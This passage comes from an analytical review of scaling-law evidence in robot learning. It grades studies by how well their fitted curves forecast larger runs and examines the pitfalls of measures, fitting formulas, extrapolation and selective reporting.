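For many jobs, the amount of task data that pretraining saves may hardly matter, because an hour of task data is easy to collect. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened a service that lets customers fine-tune its latest models on their own data. For jobs that require 99.9 percent reliability, task-specific practice looks necessary for now, since none of these general models has reached that level without it. A fair test would be to train a general model without any recordings of one job, then count its failures at that job over several thousand attempts.

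## What the cases share and where they differ

Nearly every study so far found that more data, compute or practice helped. Far fewer correctly predicted the result of a larger run, and none of those predictions was about how often a real robot completes a task.

In *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024) trained models on 8.6 years of recordings of people playing the video game *Bleeding Edge*. They trained some models to imitate the players and others to predict the next image, and measured the loss, as researchers do for text.

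### The cases side by side

The last column gives the highest grade of evidence each case reaches: (1) more input helps, (2) a curve fits the data, (3) the curve passes a forecast test, and (4) the same form and exponent hold across setups.

| Study | Input and range | Measure | Curve | Forecast test | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues (DeepMind) | Text and parameters, up to 16 billion parameters | Loss | Power law with a floor | Passed in later work | 3 |
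| Lin and colleagues (Tsinghua University and partners) | 1 to 32 rooms or objects | Score on a real robot | Power law, no floor | None | 2 |
| Generalist AI (GEN-0) | Up to 270,000 hours of manipulation | Action-prediction error | Power law, no floor | None published | 2 |
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (Xiaomi) | 2,500 to 20,000 hours of manipulation | Action-prediction error, and success rate on a real robot after post-training | None fitted | None | 1 |
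| Zheng, Niu and colleagues (NVIDIA) | 1,000 to 20,000 hours of human video | Error in predicting human movements | Log-linear | None | 2 |
| Dyna Robotics | 1,000 to 1 million hours of human video | Error on robot recordings | Power law, no floor | None published | 2 |
| Skild AI | 1,000 to 100,000 hours | Success per step on unseen tasks | None published | None published | 1 |
| *RoboJEPA* (Meta) | 2 × 10^19 to 9.5 × 10^22 FLOP | Prediction error of a world model | Power law with a changing exponent and a floor | Passed on two larger models | 3 |
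| Pearce and colleagues (Microsoft) | Compute | Loss | Power law with a floor | Passed at 10 times the compute, for a world model | 3 |
| Zheng and colleagues (Google DeepMind) | 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP | Elo in two games | Log-linear | Good at 10 times the compute, too high at 100 times | 3 |
| Khatri and colleagues (mostly Meta) | Up to 100,000 GPU-hours | Pass rate on similar problems | Sigmoidal | Passed at 2 to 3 times the compute, within one run | 3 |
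| Cheng and colleagues | 350 training steps | Benchmark scores | Log-linear and sigmoidal | Good at nearly twice the compute in mathematics, mixed elsewhere | 3, in mathematics |

All the cases at grade 3 use measures that a computer can calculate without running a robot. The DeepMind team could train each model size ten times and score every agent automatically, while Lin and colleagues needed a person to watch 40 trials for each data point. When each point takes this much work and a team has only six, it is understandably reluctant to leave the best one out of its fit.

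Cost doesn't explain every missing test. Generalist AI, NVIDIA and Dyna all measured prediction error by computer, so each could have fitted its curve without the largest run and published how well the curve predicted that run's error. Dyna's published figures make this test possible. A power law fitted to its first three errors on robot recordings predicts 0.108 at a million hours, but the measured error was 0.117. A forecast of no improvement, 0.124, would have been slightly closer. The same method works better for human recordings, where it predicts 0.053 and the measured error was 0.054. One held-out point is limited evidence, but it suggests that the robot curve is a poor basis for forecasting the result of 10 million hours.

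The grade 3 results also vary in strength. Meta's robotics team chose the one of its four formulas that best predicted the held-out models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so it used the same models to select the law and to test it. This probably made little difference with only four candidates, but a still larger model would provide a cleaner test.

No case fully reaches grade 4. Among the cases with real robots, the effect of the number of training objects comes closest. Lin and colleagues and a later team found exponents between −0.70 and −0.76, but neither tested its curve on a larger run. In general, a law's form carries over to new settings much better than its exponent.

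### Why the exponents change

Pearce and colleagues show how much an exponent can depend on the design of the model. They measured how fast the best model size grows with compute in one game, while changing the task and the way images entered the network. Either a tokeniser turned each image into 256 or 540 tokens, or a small vision network turned it into a single input.

| Task and image format | Exponent for best model size | Growth in model size for 10 times the compute |
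|---|---|---|
| Predicting images, 256 tokens each | 0.49 | 3.1 times |
| Predicting images, 540 tokens each | 0.62 | 4.2 times |
| Imitating players, 540 tokens per image | 0.32 | 2.1 times |
| Imitating players, one input per image | 0.66 | 4.6 times |

The first exponent is close to the one for text, but the third implies that most of any extra compute should go into data. A laboratory that used the wrong row would therefore train a model of the wrong size.

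The exponent for imitation may be low partly because the loss covers fewer tokens. Each image takes up 540 tokens and each action 16, and only the action tokens count towards the loss when the model imitates a player. The image tokens count when it predicts images. An action also gives less information about the situation, since a player may run straight ahead to chase an enemy or to escape one. Pearce and colleagues tested this explanation on small models trained on Shakespeare. When they computed the loss on only one character in 16 and reduced the possible answers to two classes, the exponent fell from 0.63 to 0.15.

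Part of the variation comes from the fitting method. For imitation with one input per image, tracing the best models at each budget gave 0.66, while fitting a formula to all the training curves gave 0.47. Two robot studies could therefore report results that differ by this much even if their models scaled identically.

They also found power laws in 14 days of recordings from a real robot arm, but they tested their forecast only on game data. They trained a world model with 894 million parameters, using ten times the compute of the runs used to fit the power laws. The model size and amount of data matched the predictions well. The loss was slightly worse than predicted, which they attribute to limited tuning. They did not run this test for imitation, the method behind most of the robot policies in the table.

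### What 327 papers can and can't tell us

Since exponents vary this much within one game, an average over many robots and tasks needs careful reading. In *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, Sartor and Thompson (2024) screened 327 papers and found that 13 percent included some kind of scaling study. Many of those papers reported several studies, and 214 of the studies had at least three data points. Sartor and Thompson fitted each of these 214 separately, modelling the failure rate as a power law plus a constant floor.

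The average exponent was −0.276 for data, −0.246 for model size and −0.141 for compute. "Doubling performance" in this formula means halving the part of the failure rate above the floor. Based on the median exponents, which are smaller in magnitude, that would take about 24 times the data, 56 times the parameters or 736 times the compute. The typical data study covered only a tenfold range, so even the 24-fold figure for data is an extrapolation.

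They conclude that power laws describe the results far better than straight lines, with a median R² for data scaling of 0.93 against 0.60. But their power law has three adjustable constants, one more than their straight line. A curve with three constants can pass exactly through most sets of three points that steadily level off, so a high R² is weak evidence for a power law in studies that small. Their averages also leave out the roughly one in eight studies with exponents outside the range from −1 to 0, including any in which more data made the robot worse.

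The claim that robots improve faster than language models is the least convincing. Sartor and Thompson compare their exponents with those of Kaplan and colleagues, who fitted text loss without a floor. (They also swap Kaplan's figures for data and parameters, though this hardly affects the comparison.) Hoffmann and colleagues included a floor and found a data exponent of 0.28, almost exactly the robot average. Even that match means little, because a failure rate and a language model's loss are different quantities. *Physical AI* repeats the claim without mentioning the missing floor or the difference between the quantities.

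The average also combines very different kinds of test. For tasks the robot had trained on, the mean data exponent was −0.389, so halving the removable failures takes about 6 times the data. For unseen tasks it was −0.155, so halving them takes about 87 times the data. When Sartor and Thompson kept only the studies with an R² above 0.7, they lost a third of the unseen-task studies, and the multiple for unseen tasks fell from 87 to about 25. The estimate of how much data a general-purpose robot needs therefore depends heavily on whether the studies with a poorer fit are included.

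Some of the gap between seen and unseen tasks may come from comparing different studies. *HumanScale* (2026) tested the same pretrained models on both. As human video increased from 100 to 5,000 hours, the action-prediction loss fell by 16 percent on seen tasks and 13 percent on unseen ones. This gap is much smaller, though the gap in success rates may be larger.

The evidence on compute is even more limited, because all 24 studies come from one paper. Sartor and Thompson report that pretraining uses compute more efficiently than fine-tuning does. But the statistics for "pretraining" and "kitchen tasks" are identical, including the confidence interval, so both categories appear to contain the same four studies. If so, we can't tell whether the difference in efficiency comes from pretraining or from the kitchen tasks.

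Pooled results from many robots and laboratories support the modest conclusion that more data usually helps, with diminishing returns. Sartor and Thompson say they did not aim to predict a model's performance from its inputs, and a developer shouldn't use their average for that.

### From a lower loss to a better score

Most of the robot laws in the table describe prediction error, so their practical value depends on whether lower error makes robots better at their tasks. Even in language models, which have the best-established pretraining laws, lower loss often doesn't improve task scores predictably. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores rose in a simple, predictable way as loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, changed direction,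 got worse or rose suddenly.

That percentage depends partly on the formula used to fit the results. Lourie, Hu and Cho count a sudden S-shaped rise as irregular because it is hard to extrapolate, whereas Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve. A more flexible formula would probably describe more of the tasks, but it wouldn't describe those that show no trend.

Small changes in the test also mattered. Two studies used the same training text and the same set of common-sense questions but differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean scaling law in the other. Changing the text used to measure the loss could even reverse which of two training datasets seemed better. Robot developers face the same choice when they decide whose recordings to hold out for testing. At Dyna, for example, the errors on human and robot recordings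 once moved in opposite directions.

Pearce and colleagues are more optimistic about loss. They argue that it is strongly linked to performance when every example is new, and that reports of a weak link come from small datasets that models see repeatedly. When they reanalysed simple games, they found correlations stronger than −0.94 between loss and reward. Repeated data may explain why action-prediction error misled Lin and colleagues. But repetition is hard to avoid in robotics. Xiaomi's and NVIDIA's runs on their smallest datasets both began to overfit, a sign that the models had seen the same recordings too often.

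*RoboJEPA* illustrates both views. The world models' prediction error and their success at simple reaching movements each followed a smooth law. When the arm had to go round an obstacle, the trend largely disappeared, and a model with 300 million parameters outperformed one with 1 billion. The team had trained the models to predict only two steps ahead, which left them unprepared for longer plans, and this weakness was not visible in the law for prediction error. After the team retrained the final stage with ten-step predictions and sharper images, performance rose clearly with compute.

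### How a measure can create or hide a law

Suppose a robot's failure rate on each step of a task follows a power law, halving with every tenfold increase in data. If the task has ten steps and the robot can't recover from a mistake, its success rate on the whole task does not follow a power law.

| Data | Failures per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 40% | 0.6% |
| 10× | 20% | 11% |
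| 100× | 10% | 35% |
| 1,000× | 5% | 60% |
| 10,000× | 2.5% | 78% |

The same steady improvement can look different depending on what a team measures. A team that ran 20 trials with the smallest dataset would most likely see no successes, and might conclude that the skill emerged suddenly with more data. Another team, measuring only from 10× to 1,000×, would find an almost perfect log-linear law, with success rising about 25 points for each tenfold increase in data. That law would predict 85 percent success at 10,000×, which is 7 points too high.

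Relative ratings have no ceiling, which is one reason Elo worked well in Starpilot and Craftax. But they ignore the size of each win, so a rating can rise while useful performance hardly changes.

Elo ratings can also hide progress when trials are scored only as success or failure. If one robot succeeds 99 percent of the time and another 90 percent, most of their matches are draws. The better robot's expected score is 54.5 percent, a lead of only 31 Elo points. But it fails a tenth as often, which would matter far more to a factory.

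Poor tuning can also hide a scaling law. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 4 to 34 million parameters and varied how many combinations of settings they tried at each size. No scaling law was visible with 4 combinations, one appeared with 64, and it was accurate with 256. Smaller models were also more sensitive to their settings, so a team that uses one configuration for every size may exaggerate the benefit of a larger model. Robot models are much bigger than these, but few of the robot studies report a comparable search, so poor tuning would be worth ruling out before attributing a plateau to model size.

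### Two curves through the same points

The choice of formula matters most beyond the measured range. Let x be the amount of data as a multiple of the smallest dataset, and consider two formulas for a robot's failure rate:

Power law: F = 0.40 × x^−0.30

Saturating curve: F = 0.10 + 0.30 × x^−0.475

The second never falls below 10 percent, perhaps because the robot's camera can't see some of the objects it has to grasp.

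| Data | Power law | Saturating curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 3.2× | 28.3% | 27.4% |
| 10× | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 100× | 10.0% | 13.4% |
| 1,000× | 5.0% | 11.1% |
| 10,000× | 2.5% | 10.4% |

The curves never differ by more than about one percentage point over the first tenfold increase in data, which is the range covered by the typical data study in Sartor and Thompson. Telling them apart in the middle of that range would take nearly 9,000 trials, even if their end points were known exactly. At 100 times the data, about 400 trials would be enough. A larger run is therefore far more informative than more testing within that range.

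Even if a fitted curve passes one forecast test, its estimate of the lowest possible error may be wrong. In the simulated kitchen, *RoboJEPA*'s ordinary power law had an error floor of 0.075, and the version with a changing exponent had a floor of 0.171. Their average forecast errors on the larger held-out models were 0.0037 and 0.0014, respectively. Both forecasts were close, but the floors differ by more than a factor of two.

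### Missing failures

Published curves may also be a favourable sample of the curves researchers measured. Sartor and Thompson suspect that robotics papers underreport tasks on which the models never succeed. Many of the studies they found have only two or three data points. Even if extra data had no effect, three noisy measurements would rise in order one time in six, so if a field published only rising curves, some of them would be due to chance.

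*LAPT-Scale* (2026) contains one of the few reported failures of scaling. A robot model with no human video succeeded in 55 percent of attempts. After pretraining on 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 hours of video labelled with hand movements, the rates were 58, 75 and 55 percent. Each rate comes from 60 trials, so the final drop could be partly chance, but the largest dataset brought no measurable benefit over using no video. With the paper's own labelling method, the rates were 63, 80 and 85 percent. The failure was reported as the weaker side of a comparison, and it would have been much harder to publish if hand-movement labels had been the paper's main proposal.

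Researchers can also choose a setup because it scales predictably, and then measure its scaling law. *RoboJEPA* reports choosing its image encoder partly because early experiments with it scaled predictably, while those with an older encoder did not. The choice makes sense for building a good model. But while the result shows that a predictable setup exists, it is weaker evidence of how common such setups are.

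Companies have another reason to present their curves favourably. Generalist AI says it uses its estimates to discuss with partners how much more data a task needs. A smooth curve helps to justify spending on that data, and publishing a missed forecast would undermine the case for it. The curve may still be right, and the company did use blind comparisons for its robot tests, but the absence of a published miss is weak evidence that the forecasts succeed. Commercial ownership alone isn't the problem, since Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft ran most of the forecast tests in the table.

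Researchers are under pressure to present their results as new. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) describes its results on 3,000 to 20,000 hours as the "first empirical evidence" of favourable scaling in real-world robot learning, more than a year after Lin and colleagues released theirs. Claims can also become stronger when others repeat them. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey updated since its first release, says that Khatri's formula allows reliable extrapolation from "early, cheap runs to large-scale performance", although the early part of the longest experiment took 50,000 GPU-hours.
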